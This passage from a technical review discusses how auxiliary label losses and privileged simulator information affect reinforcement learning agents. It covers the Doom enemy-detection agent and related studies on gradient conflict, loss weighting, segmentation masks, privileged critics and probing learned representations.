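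They also show how a network can develop features for stages that never bring a reward. When only the last stage gives a reward, the first update teaches the network something about that stage. The network's estimates for that stage, though still inaccurate, then serve as targets for the stage before it, and learning moves back one stage per update. With enough data and a wide enough network, the error falls roughly exponentially with the number of updates.

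The reward signal weakens, however, as it passes back to earlier stages. In Li and colleagues' construction, the part of the value that depends on the choice of action shrinks by a constant factor with each stage. That factor is 96 even in the most favourable case their formula allows, which has four-dimensional observations. This is partly because actions in their tasks barely affect what happens next, so the figure is not an estimate for Doom. Still, the weakening is one reason labels might help even when reward alone is enough in principle, since a label is as informative in a frame long before a kill as in the frame of the kill itself.

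More practical work supports the same conclusion. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that value and reward losses may be too sparse for efficient learning. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), an auxiliary loss for predicting the network's own next features was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. The paper tentatively suggests that this loss helps the network retain information when the reward is uninformative.

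### Which distinctions a label preserves

If a prediction head is perfect, two frames with different labels must produce different outputs in the shared layers, since the head would otherwise give both frames the same prediction. For the Doom label, the shared layers must therefore distinguish frames with an enemy from frames without one, but they need not encode where the enemy is.

The guarantee becomes stronger if the network must also predict how its features will change. In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) study an encoder with a model that predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and a head that predicts auxiliary values. If the environment is deterministic and both predictions have zero error, the encoder must give different features to any two observations whose auxiliary values differ now or would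 differ after the same sequence of actions.

They tested this with images of zero to eight objects, where each action added or removed one object and the auxiliary head predicted a reward that was 1 for only one of the nine counts. The reward has only two values, but the encoder formed nine clusters, one per count, because each count is a different number of steps from the rewarded one. Training on the reward alone separated the images only roughly, into groups of zero to two, three to five and six to eight objects. Training on feature prediction alone mapped all the images to nearly the same point.

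In Doom, an enemy at the left edge of the screen and one in the centre have the same label, but a small turn to the right removes only the first from view. A network that predicted the effects of turning as well as the label would therefore have to encode something about position, but the Doom agent had no loss for predicting those effects.

As Yu and colleagues point out, the theorem prevents the encoder from merging observations that differ in the relevant way but does not force it to merge equivalent ones. An encoder that detects enemies perfectly could also have any number of filters for brightness, wall texture or floor colour.

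Labels can nevertheless suppress irrelevant information when space is limited. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) analyses a linear model that compresses the change between two frames into a short code meant to represent the action. If something else in the scene moves at random, the code may capture that instead. Adding a head that predicts the true action can keep this noise out, and in simulations labelling 1% of the data was enough. The toy example has the same structure, since its one feature could represent either of two things. A layer with 32 filters has more room, so labels do less to make it discard information.

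An auxiliary task may also be more useful alongside value learning than on its own, or the reverse. *When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) explains why predicting the network's own next features works well as an auxiliary task, while reconstructing the observation can give more useful features when a network trains on that task alone. The theory assumes a linear model, but experiments with nonlinear networks supported it. If enemy labels behave similarly, an agent that trains its filters first on labels and then on reward may do worse than one that trains on both together, even with identical labels.

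### When the two gradients disagree

Two tasks conflict when a step that reduces one loss increases the other. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) tests for this with the cosine similarity of the two losses' gradients, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

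One example has a single parameter θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². At θ = −20, both losses fall as θ rises, so the auxiliary task helps. At θ = 5, the main loss still falls as θ rises but the auxiliary loss grows, so the cosine similarity between their gradients is −1. The same auxiliary task can therefore help early in training and do harm later.

Du and colleagues add the auxiliary gradient to the shared layers only when its similarity to the main gradient is at least zero. They prove that, with small enough steps, training then converges to a local minimum of the main loss, though not necessarily faster than without the auxiliary task. The proof requires the main update to be the gradient of some loss. They note that Q-learning's update is not the gradient of any loss, so the guarantee does not strictly cover a DQN.

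The method can also discard useful gradients. In the toy example, the value and label gradients, each averaged over the fifty frames, have a similarity above 0.99 at the start, mainly because both lower the brightness weight. But in a frame where the enemy survives, the similarity is −1. If the test were applied frame by frame, it would reject the label gradient in four out of five frames with an enemy, removing most of the training signal about what an enemy looks like. Larger batches reduce the problem, but the test can still wrongly reject the label gradient if a batch contains no kill.

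Du and colleagues found that the similarity test could help or hurt learning in small grid mazes where the auxiliary task was to imitate a teacher. In one experiment, the teacher had learned in mazes with extra rewards that were missing from the new ones. An agent that learned from reward alone scored slightly above 1 point after 10,000 steps. An agent trained on the sum of the reward and imitation gradients improved quickly but stalled at about 1 point, while one that used the similarity test reached 3. When the teacher was perfect, adding the gradients worked better than using the test, because noise in the gradients caused the test to filter out useful guidance from the teacher.

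A high similarity does not prove that an auxiliary task is useful either. If the two gradients are perfectly aligned, adding the auxiliary gradient has the same effect as raising the learning rate. Du and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to gradients that are only partly aligned, because the auxiliary task can then build features that the main task will need later. They also accept that a step could help in the long run even if it temporarily worsens the main loss.

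Some conflicts come from the output layer rather than the tasks. In the toy example, the label loss keeps raising f in frames with an enemy and lowering it in frames without one, because that makes the detector more confident. If the Q-head's weight stays at 0.2, joint training settles at values of 0.53 for a shot at an enemy and −0.46 for a shot at nothing, instead of the correct 0.2 and 0. If the Q-head can learn its own weight and constant, a weight of about 0.04 and a constant of about 0.09 give both correct values from the same feature. A negative similarity in the shared layers may therefore mean only that the heads have not yet adapted.

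### Choosing the loss weight

For one simplified setting, the best loss weight has an exact value. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, study a "student" network that learns two noisy outputs of a "teacher" network of the same size. In the linear case, with small learning rates and equally noisy outputs, the final error on the main task is

error = ε0·[1 − ρ²·λ(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)]

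where ε0 is the error without the auxiliary task and ρ measures how closely the two tasks are related. The best λ is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, however closely related they are. With identical tasks, this weight reduces the error by 17%; with ρ = 0.5, by about 4%; and with unrelated tasks, not at all. At λ = 1 the benefit disappears, and at λ = 2 identical tasks give an error 67% higher than no auxiliary task.

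Even a second copy of the main task can do harm. It helps to average out noise in the training data, but it also makes each update larger, so the weights fluctuate more near the solution. Milanesio and colleagues describe the best λ as a compromise between these two effects.

The figure of 0.41 is not a recommendation for a Doom agent, because the theory covers supervised learning with fixed output weights, and the formula gives the final error, not the speed of learning. The theory also assumes that both losses are in the same units, whereas the Doom agent combines a squared error in game points with a cross-entropy. One of the paper's extensions is more relevant. It shows that the auxiliary task should get more weight when its labels are less noisy than those of the main task. Labels from the game engine are exact, while returns depend on luck and on the agent's own unreliable estimates.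 Milanesio and colleagues also report a preliminary result that bears more directly on learning speed. Some networks that got stuck when learning the main task alone reached the solution with an auxiliary task.

Experiments in ViZDoom confirm that the auxiliary loss weight can be too high as well as too low. In *Work in Progress*, Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal (2020) trained agents in three scenarios to also predict the screen image, either the current one or a discounted sum of future ones. The best weight was 10 or 100 in two scenarios and 500 in the third. These weights are large because of how they scaled the loss, but the differences between scenarios suggest that a weight tuned for one Doom task may work poorly in another. They speculate that a low weight makes the updates too small to escape bad solutions, while a high one interferes with learning the policy.

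The best weight may also change during training. Because early value targets are so unreliable, there is a good case for starting with a high weight and reducing it later. Lyle's doctoral thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), links the unstructured targets of early training to a tendency of agents to memorize instead of generalizing. It also finds that networks can lose their ability to fit new targets as training goes on, so a poor start may do lasting harm. Once the value targets are good, the labels help less and may compete for the same filters.

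Du and colleagues tried one such schedule on the Atari game Breakout, with a half-trained teacher as the auxiliary signal. Imitating the teacher throughout training made the agent learn quickly but limited its final score. Switching the imitation off once the gradient similarity fell below a threshold kept the fast start and let the agent keep improving. Enemy labels should require less caution than a half-trained teacher because they remain correct however good the agent becomes.

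### A feature can be present and unused

Suppose the Q-head in the toy example gives f a weight of 0 instead of 0.2, and Q depends on other features of the image. The value gradient on w1 and w2 is an error multiplied by this weight, so it is zero in every frame. The label gradient is still −0.354 on both weights when an enemy is visible and +0.622 on the brightness weight when none is. f becomes an excellent enemy detector, and a linear probe could easily read the label from it. But changing f by hand would not change any Q-value, so f has no effect on the policy.

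This can change, because the Q-head's weight on f is also learned. Its gradient is (Q − y)·f, which averages to zero only if the remaining errors in the value estimate are uncorrelated with f. If the agent had no other features, kills would coincide with high values of f and the weight would soon grow. In a large network, other filters may already supply the same information, in which case the value loss does little to increase the weight on f.

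Even a non-zero weight is not enough for the feature to affect behaviour. With several actions, each has its own weight v_a on the feature and a remainder c_a that depends on everything else:

Q(a) = v_a·f + c_a

If v_a is 0.2 for shooting, turning left and turning right, the sight of an enemy raises all three values equally and does not change which action the agent chooses. The feature still helps to predict the return, so the value loss may well preserve it. It affects the choice only if the weights differ enough between actions to change which value is highest. The label loss contains none of these weights, so the agent can predict the labels perfectly whatever the values of v_a, even if they are all equal.

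## Training comparisons with other labels and other uses of them

Lample and Chaplot's evidence comes from one game and one label, and they mention no repeated runs. Other researchers have since trained agents with and without labelled targets, in some cases many times. Each of these studies changes the label, the learning algorithm or the kind of input, so none repeats the Doom comparison, but they show when a label helps most and whether its benefit disappears with longer training. Several other studies use the same kind of information as an extra input to the agent or as an aid to the critic.

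### A counting task with adjustable difficulty

In the most controlled comparison, which used no images, Allchin (2026, *When Does Reward Teach State?*) trained agents to steer a hidden automaton, a simple machine that is in one of a few states and changes state with each symbol it receives. In one family of tasks, the symbols are binary digits that form a number. The agent chooses about half of the digits and the environment picks the rest at random. The agent earns 1 point at the end if the number is divisible by k and nothing otherwise.

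The automaton's state is the remainder so far. If k is 5 and the remainder is 3, reading a 1 doubles the remainder and adds 1. This makes 7, so the new remainder is 2. The agent sees every digit but has to work out and remember the remainder.

The agents had a recurrent layer similar to an LSTM and learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation). This algorithm adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and uses value estimates only to judge how well the actions turned out. Some agents also had an auxiliary head that predicted the true remainder. Allchin used five random seeds and divided each agent's success rate by the best rate that any player could achieve.

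| k | Score with reward alone | Gain from the label | Score with the label | Share of the label-trained probe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 | 0.89 | 0.31 |

The last column concerns how well a linear probe could read the remainder from the network, measured by how far its accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common state. At k = 11, this margin was only 0.31 times as large for agents trained on reward alone as for agents trained with the label.

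The label added almost nothing where PPO alone was already near the best possible score, and between 0.25 and 0.43 elsewhere. The gain does not rise steadily with k. It closely matches how far PPO alone fell short of the best possible score, because the labelled agents scored close to 1 for every k up to 9.

Scores for agents trained without labels also varied widely between seeds, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.25 at k = 5 and ±0.27 at k = 7. Under such conditions, comparing one run with labels to one without, as Lample and Chaplot seem to have done, could show anything from no effect to a very large one.

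In Allchin's experiments, extra training without labels helped on one task but not on another. On the first, a weaker algorithm, A2C, scored 0.51 at k = 3 without labels, about the same as random play. With five times as much training it reached 0.95, and its probe result nearly matched that of PPO agents trained with the label, so a label could have done little more than speed up learning on that task. On the second, which rewards an even number of 1s, A2C still scored about the same as random play across ten seeds after the same extra training.

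The even-number task is hard because a single random digit makes odd and even equally likely. The final reward therefore carries no information about the agent's earlier choices unless the agent already reacts to later digits, but the true state is available as a target at every step.

More generally, training with reward tends to work poorly when no symbol ever leads from two different states to the same one, so that the agent has to keep track of the whole history. Allchin trained agents on 103 randomly generated automata of this kind, and the probe recovered less than half of what it could have in 86 of them, compared with 20 of 50 other automata. Whether an enemy is visible depends only on the current frame, so if labels help with it, the reason is more likely to be that the image is hard to read or that reward is scarce than that the agent needs to remember.

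A denser reward worked about as well as the label. When Allchin rewarded agents at each step for moving to a state with better prospects, the probe result was 0.30 on the even-number task and 0.35 at k = 3, compared with 0.28 and 0.36 for the label. Calculating that reward also requires the true state, so this method uses privileged information too.

On a task that rewards sequences ending in 1000, agents trained on reward alone achieved only 0.41 of the best score, even though a probe could easily read the state from them. A label probably would not solve this problem, because the agents already had the information. Lample and Chaplot's first agent could also have had the information and still played badly.

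Allchin also tested whether seven label-trained agents used what they had learned to predict, by editing their activations to represent a different state. The preferred action changed to the one that suited the new state in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size. This result is informative because the label loss does not require it, but these agents' label was the complete hidden state of the task, which gives a network much more to act on than a single yes/no fact about a Doom frame. The automaton agents also had no convolutional layers and did not take pixels as input.

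### A robot arm that imitates an expert

Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) used images in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*. They tested on MetaWorld, a set of 50 simulated tasks in which a robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons or moves objects around a table. The policy learned by imitating 50 expert demonstrations per task, without reward.

The labels came from the simulator and described each object's position, orientation, size and material, the lighting, and the arm's pose. Dong and colleagues added the label loss, weighted by λ, to the imitation loss. Gradients from both losses reached the shared image-processing network, or backbone, as in the Doom agent. They tried five backbones, all vision transformers pretrained on large image collections. Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches instead of sliding filters across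 it.

| Backbone | Imitation only | Labels first, then imitation | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (ImageNet) | 0.683 | 0.722 | 0.740 |
| MoCo v3 | 0.671 | 0.719 | 0.743 |
| MAE | 0.648 | 0.680 | 0.712 |
| CLIP | 0.765 | 0.788 | 0.801 |
| DINOv2 | 0.767 | 0.784 | 0.795 |

Joint training raised the success rate for every backbone, by between 2.8 and 7.2 percentage points. As in the counting tasks, the weakest agents gained most. Dong and colleagues give no error bars for this comparison, but in a separate test with frozen backbones they repeated the training five times and found standard errors of at most 0.004. If training the whole network is about as stable, the gains are much too large to be noise.

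The Doom experiment left open whether the agent needs to learn the labels and the task at the same time. The middle column shows that training on labels first and then dropping them gave between half and two thirds of the full gain. Much of the benefit therefore came from starting with better features, but keeping the label loss throughout still helped. Without the label loss, the imitation loss may gradually overwrite some of what the backbone has learned about objects.

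For CLIP, Dong and colleagues also recorded the success rate during training. Without labels, it rose to 0.765 after 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and then levelled off, ending at 0.769 after 30. With labels, it was already 0.774 after 15 epochs and ended at 0.811. The agent trained with labels was ahead by 3 to 4 percentage points at every checkpoint, so the labels both sped up learning and raised the final success rate. Lample and Chaplot's curves could not separate these two effects.

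An imitating agent has a correct action to copy in every frame, so scarce reward cannot explain this gain. Labels can evidently help even when the main task already provides a dense signal. Fifty demonstrations are few, and a network can often match them by relying on accidental details of the image. Labels may steer it towards the objects themselves.

Which labels matter seems to depend on the task. Before the joint training, Dong and colleagues measured how accurately simple layers could predict the state from each of nine frozen backbones. Policies tended to perform better when built on backbones that gave more accurate predictions, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.87 in four settings. Orientation and joint angles were the most informative labels in MetaWorld, while position and shape were the most informative in a simulated kitchen. They found these subsets by trying combinations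 of seven groups of labels and keeping the best, which is risky with only nine backbones to compare.

### Images, depth and reward as alternative targets

The comparisons so far have been between training with a label and training without any auxiliary target. Many agents already have an auxiliary target, which a label may replace. For example, some agents use a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next so that the policy can practise on imagined experience. These models often learn by reconstructing the image that the agent sees.

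Krinner, Aljalbout and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models*, replaced that image with 24 numbers from the simulator, including the position, orientation and velocity of a racing drone. The drone had to fly a figure-of-eight course through gates using 64-by-64-pixel images, which a convolutional encoder processed. The agent needed the 24 numbers only during training.

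Krinner and colleagues found that two world models, their own design and the established system DreamerV3, learned from fewer interactions when they predicted the state instead of the image. The difference was larger for their own design. They show the results as curves and give no single figure for the gain. They argue that an encoder trained to reproduce an image has to keep details that are irrelevant to flying. Conversely, a distant gate may be the most important thing in view but occupy only a few pixels and contribute little to the image error.

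This resembles the Doom agent in using pixels and convolutional layers. But the comparison shows only that the state was a better target than the image, not how an agent with neither target would have performed.

Depth is another label that a game engine can supply. Mirowski and colleagues used it in maze navigation at about the time of the Doom work. *Combo-Action* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2019) reports that Mirowski's agents also had to recognise when they had returned to a place they had already visited, and that the two tasks improved performance dramatically. Depth is relevant to navigation, as the presence of enemies is to combat. It also covers every part of the image, so predicting it demands more of the shared layers than predicting a single yes/no label does.

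In 2016, Jaderberg and colleagues used auxiliary tasks that need no labels from the game engine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Doom using Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Papoudakis, Chatzidimitriou and Mitkas, 2018) applied three of these tasks to Doom. In the first, the agent trains its value estimates again on stored experience. In the second, it predicts from three frames whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of the examples have a non-zero reward because such rewards are rare in play. In the third, the agent uses an extra output to learn which actions would change the pixels on the screen most, on the assumption that large changes often accompany important events.

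Like Lample and Chaplot, Papoudakis and colleagues used one network for fighting and another for exploring, but they replaced the enemy detector with the exploring network's reward prediction. The exploring network's reward fell only when the agent was hurt or killed, so a predicted loss suggested an enemy nearby. This signal was imprecise. The agent did better when it also switched to fighting after a predicted gain, even though the exploring network's reward rose when the agent picked up objects.

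On two unfamiliar maps, the combined agent averaged 5.89 and 12.94 kills, compared with 4.99 and 10.23 for the fighting network alone. On one of the training maps, however, the combination cut kills from 14.70 to 7.57. Papoudakis and colleagues report no results for an agent without the auxiliary tasks or for one with the original detector, so they provide little evidence on whether reward prediction can replace a label.

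In a more direct test of a label-free task, Allchin found that predicting the current step's symbol did not improve learning on two of the automaton tasks and could lower the score. The environment draws its symbols at random regardless of the hidden state, so knowing the state can help predict only the symbols the agent chooses. Training a network to predict a target that is mostly unrelated to the hidden information does little to make it learn that information.

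### Object masks as an extra input

In all the designs above, the network has to predict the privileged information, but an engine can also supply it as part of the agent's input. Huang (2024), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation*, did this in Doom with segmentation masks, which are images where each pixel's value encodes the type of object it belongs to. The masks distinguished 13 classes, including walls, living opponents, dead opponents, shotguns and medical kits.

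Huang trained PPO agents with convolutional layers and no memory to fight eight of the game's built-in bots. One version received the ordinary colour image, another only the mask, and a third the image with the mask as a fourth channel. Each trained for 4 million steps on one map and then played 400 matches on each test map.

On the training map, the agent given only the colour image averaged 15.2 frags, and the agent given only the mask did equally well. The agent given both averaged 19.3, or 27% more. On an unfamiliar open map where every player starts with a shotgun, adding the mask raised the average from 17.7 to 21.5. Players didn't need to search for a weapon there, so easier recognition of shotguns cannot account for the whole benefit.

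The 400 matches measure each agent's ability precisely, but not how much that ability would vary if the agent were trained again. Huang tried several learning rates for each kind of input and kept the best agent, but does not report repeating the training with different seeds. Runs varied a lot in Allchin's study, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

An agent trained with masks as input also needs them when it plays. Huang therefore trained a second, much larger network to produce them from the screen, using about 247,000 frames labelled by the engine. The agent with both inputs still averaged 19.2 frags on the training map when it used these predicted masks, but the extra network halved its processing speed.

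Errors in the masks mattered more when masks were the agent's only input. On a maze-like map that neither network had seen, the mask-only agent scored 9.1 frags with perfect masks and 7.8 with predicted ones. An auxiliary head avoids this risk because the agent can play without the head's predictions.

### Why a mask helped and a yes/no signal did not

In the 2016 ablation, feeding a separate detector's output to the LSTM brought no improvement. This seems to conflict with Huang's result, but the detector's output did not include the enemy's position. A mask of 256 by 144 pixels assigns a class to each pixel, so it shows where the enemy is, how large it appears and whether it is dead.

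Where the information enters the network also matters. The 2016 signal entered after the convolutional layers. Huang's mask goes through those layers with the image, so a filter can respond to an opponent just to the right of the crosshair.

Another possible reason is the reliability of the extra input. Huang's agents trained with perfect masks from the first frame, whereas the 2016 detector may have been poor, and an LSTM is unlikely to learn to rely on a signal that is often wrong. The agents also differed in their learning algorithm, available actions and image resolution, any of which could affect how useful the extra input was.

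The format of a mask can spoil the information in it. Huang describes an earlier Doom study in which predicted masks worked only slightly better than colour images, and suggests that the study's image processing was part of the reason. That study turned the classes into colours and then shrank the picture, which blends neighbouring colours. If red stands for a wall and blue for the floor, the edge between them turns purple, which may be the colour for an enemy.

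To separate these explanations, a researcher could fill the fourth channel with a single value indicating whether an enemy is visible, and compare the results with those from the full mask. If the single value helped nearly as much, the 2016 signal contained enough information, and the problem was its accuracy or where it entered the network.

Allchin comes closest to comparing information as an input with information as a target. In one experiment at k = 5, agents saw an extra symbol at each step, which revealed the true state 10% of the time and was random otherwise. Seeing the symbol raised the score to 0.90, from 0.50 with pure noise. Also having to predict the symbol before it appeared raised the score to 0.93. But on sequences much longer than those in training, prediction raised it from 0.61 to 0.80. Seeing the symbol was therefore enough for the agents to learn the task, and predicting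 it mainly helped them generalise.

### Detectors that guide hand-written actions

Huang and colleagues used two separate networks in Doom. One drew boxes around enemies, which avoided the limits of a yes/no signal by predicting positions, and the other estimated the average depth in each cell of a grid with three rows and six columns. A DRQN chose whether to move forward, turn or look around. Hand-written rules translated each choice into a series of key presses, and the depth estimates determined how far to walk and in which direction to turn. Whenever the detector found an enemy, another rule interrupted the current action and made the agent turn towards the box and fire when the crosshair was inside it.

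The DRQN trained with the true boxes and depths from the engine. The two networks, which shared no layers with the DRQN, supplied the boxes and depths only at test time. The design therefore shows how accurate labels can affect behaviour, but not how labels change an agent's own convolutional layers.

In matches on ten unfamiliar maps, the agent averaged 27.86 frags. In the same matches, Lample and Chaplot's competition bot, Arnold, averaged 6.96, and YanShi, which also used an object detector, averaged 9.83. The detector worked on images of 1024 by 576 pixels, more than nine times the DRQN's input resolution in each direction, which must have made distant enemies much easier to find.

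The rules account for much of this performance. In a separate set of matches between variants of the agent, the complete version averaged 26.35 frags, while a version that chose its high-level actions at random still averaged 17.62. Huang and colleagues did not test a version without the detector or the depth network, so the contribution of each is unknown. A detector with a firing rule does not guarantee success, since TUHO had both and finished well behind Arnold in the 2016 competition.

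### Privileged state for the critic alone

Researchers can also give privileged information to the critic but not to the actor, the network that chooses the actions. The critic's better value estimates then give the actor a more accurate signal about which actions worked. The critic's gradient does not reach the actor's image-processing layers, so the labels can influence those layers only through this signal.

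In *One Phase Is Enough*, Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) trained an actor that processed camera images with DINOv3, a large vision network trained on natural images. They kept DINOv3's weights frozen, so reinforcement learning with PPO changed only the smaller layers that turned its output into movements of a robot arm. The critic received the positions and velocities of objects from the simulator.

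The paper compares this agent with a common alternative, in which a teacher learns the task from the true state and a student then learns to imitate the teacher from images. In simulation, the agent inserted a peg into a hole in 82.3% of attempts and the student in 78.5%. On a real arm, the rates were 66.7% and 23.3% for inserting the peg, and 76.7% and 30.0% for pushing a T-shaped block into place. The real-arm figures come from 30 trials of the best of three training runs for each method.

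Both methods used privileged state during training, so the comparison is about which way of using it is better. Marangola and colleagues did not train their agent with an ordinary critic, so the contribution of the privileged information is unknown. In Krinner and colleagues' drone experiments, a PPO agent with a privileged critic completed the course in 44% of attempts, compared with 100% for the world models. The PPO agent learned its convolutional encoder from scratch along with its policy. But the agents differed in much more than their use of privileged state, so the result is weak evidence against privileged critics.

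Agents with frozen encoders may not need labels to learn good visual features, because a network trained on millions of photographs may already represent objects well enough. Lample and Chaplot, who used small convolutional layers, did not consider this option. Dong and colleagues found that labels improved even pretrained networks of this sort, including a predecessor of DINOv3, when they let the weights change. But changing the weights can make a network too dependent on how the simulator looks. When Marangola and colleagues let the student's encoder learn as well, the student's real-world success fell from 23.3% to 6.7% with the peg and from 30.0% to 16.7% with the block. They did not try training the encoder on labels, which might cause the same problem or might protect against it by focusing the features on objects.

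The studies measure success on different scales, so the gains in the table below cannot be ranked against each other. The last column lists what each agent needs during play besides its ordinary observations and its own network.

| Study | Privileged information or other target | How the agent uses it | Agent | Measured gain | Needed at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lample and Chaplot | Whether an enemy is visible | Prediction target | DRQN, Doom images | K/D ratio from below 2.0 to above 4.0 | Nothing for the fighting network |
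| Allchin | True state of the automaton | Prediction target | Recurrent PPO, symbols | −0.01 to +0.43 of the best possible score | Nothing |
| Dong and colleagues | Objects, lighting and arm pose | Prediction target | Imitation policy, images | +2.8 to +7.2 percentage points | Nothing |
| Krinner and colleagues | Drone state | Prediction target in place of the image | World model, images | Faster learning, shown as curves | Nothing |
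| Papoudakis and colleagues | Sign of the next reward | Prediction target and switch | Recurrent actor-critic, Doom images | Not isolated | Reward-prediction output |
| Huang | Class of each pixel | Extra input | PPO, Doom images | 15.2 to 19.3 frags | Segmentation network |
| Huang and colleagues | Enemy boxes and depth | Input to hand-written rules | DRQN, Doom images | Not isolated | Detector and depth network |
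| Marangola and colleagues | Object positions and velocities | Input to the critic | PPO, frozen image encoder | Not isolated | Nothing |

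## What can be decoded from agents trained with and without labels

Linear probes on the frozen network can help show what the labels have changed inside an agent, which a higher score does not reveal. But probes recover a good deal of information even from an untrained network, so one result means little until researchers compare it with results from networks trained differently.

### Reference points from Atari

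Anand and colleagues made such a comparison in 2019, using the labels they had found in the memory of Atari games. They trained several convolutional encoders, each of which turns a frame into 256 numbers. They then froze the encoders and fitted a linear classifier to each one for every variable, using 35,000 frames. They left out variables whose values were too predictable and kept test frames out of the training data. They scored the classifiers by F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

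The two lower reference points are always guessing the most common value and probing an encoder with random weights. The upper reference point is a "supervised" encoder, whose convolutional layers are trained on the labels through the classifier's gradient. It uses the same label loss as joint training, but no reinforcement learning loss. ST-DIM, the method Anand and colleagues proposed, trains the encoder without labels to tell whether two frames, or patches of them, come from consecutive moments.

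| Variables | Most common value | Random encoder | ST-DIM | Supervised encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects (balls, missiles) | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Player's position | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other positions, including enemies | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock and lives | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Average over 22 games | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

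On average, the random encoder's performance is 44% of the way from guessing to the supervised encoder's. The figure is 58% for the score, clock and lives, but only 10% for small objects. Training on labels therefore helps most when the object to detect occupies few pixels, as when a Doom agent looks at a distant enemy about three pixels wide.

None of these encoders was trained on reward, so the benchmark does not show where an ordinary game-playing agent would fall on its scale, or how much an auxiliary head would raise that agent's score.

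### A head that describes the agent's situation

In *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) probed agents that learned from reward, some trained with labels and some without. Their agent, STRAT, has an auxiliary head that predicts a short description of the agent's situation, written in sentence templates. The description gives the agent's position and direction, the goal, the current subgoal, the last action and whether it helped, and what the agent is carrying. It contains 90 words and symbols, of which 24 can vary.

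The tasks come from XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with hidden rules. For example, bringing two objects together may turn them into a third, which the agent may need for its goal. Nobody tells the agent the goal or the rules. It receives one reward at the end of a successful episode, and the reward is larger if it finishes early. The subgoal labels come from a program that uses the simulator's rules to work backwards from the goal and list the necessary steps.

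One label is computed from the critic's value estimate instead of coming from the simulator. It marks an action as having brought the agent "closer" if that estimate rose afterwards. The label must be unreliable early in training, but replacing it with the true distance to the target made little difference.

Nasir and colleagues compared STRAT with an agent that had the same network and learning algorithm (PPO) but no label loss. They used 60 tasks, 15 of each kind, with ten random seeds per configuration.

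| Tasks | What the agent must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Reach or hold an object already on the grid | Both agents succeed |
| Medium | Make the goal object first, then reach or hold it | STRAT does better on all 15 |
| Hard | Make an object and place it beside another | STRAT does better on 40%; neither solves the rest |
| Hardest | Line up objects at some step along the way | Neither succeeds |

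The pattern resembles that in the counting tasks, where labels helped most when training on reward alone worked poorly. It does not extend to the hardest tasks, where the agents presumably almost never reach a reward by chance, and a good description of the situation does not replace a reward.

On two of the medium tasks, Nasir and colleagues trained agents with only some of the labels. Agents trained with only goal and subgoal labels had an average return of about 0.1 on the first task and collapsed on the second. Agents trained with only position and action labels did well, as did those trained with all the labels except those about the action. On the second task, both groups had a higher average return than agents trained with all the labels. Agents trained without position labels did worse. The comparisons between partial sets are less secure than the one between all the labels and none,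 because the abbreviations for the variants change within the paper and the results include a variant without goals and subgoals that is missing from the list of planned ablations.

Nasir and colleagues explain the failure of the goal labels by analogy with people, who cannot find a landmark in a strange place without some sense of where they are. A simpler reason may be that the goal labels are too easy to predict. If each agent trains on a single task, as the separate results for each task suggest, its goal label never changes and its subgoal label changes only when it completes a step of the task. The head can then predict both by always giving the same answer, which leaves its error close to zero and sends almost no gradient to the shared layers. Position, by contrast, changes with nearly every move forward. The agent sees only a five-by-five window of a nine-by-nine world, so it often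 has to remember its moves to know where it is.

### How cheaply a probe can learn the answer

A probe might reach 95% accuracy on two networks but need a hundred examples for one and ten thousand for the other. Accuracy alone would not show this difference, so Nasir and colleagues measured description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the network's activations.

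The calculation divides the data into blocks. The probe trains on the first t_i examples, predicts the labels in the next block, and pays for each according to the probability p_i it gave the correct answer:

L = t_1·log2 K + Σ_i Σ_(j in block i) −log2 p_i(y_j)

K is the number of possible labels, and the first term covers the first block, before any probe has been trained. The probe then trains again with that block included. Nasir and colleagues start with a block of 0.2% of the data and double the block size each time. They report a compression ratio, n·log2 K / L, where n is the number of examples and L is the total number of bits needed to encode their labels. For 1,000 frames with a yes/no label, encoding the labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. If a probe reduces this to 200 bits, the ratio is 5. Early mistakes lower the ratio of a probe that learns slowly, even if it becomes accurate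 later.

They probed checkpoints from 40 points in training. The compression of target visibility (whether the target object is in view) rose steadily for STRAT, but not for PPO or the agent with only goal and subgoal labels. The same was true of the task phase, meaning which subgoal the agent was working on. Target visibility is the closest counterpart to the Doom label, and STRAT's description does not include it, so the labels made a related but unlabelled fact easier to decode.

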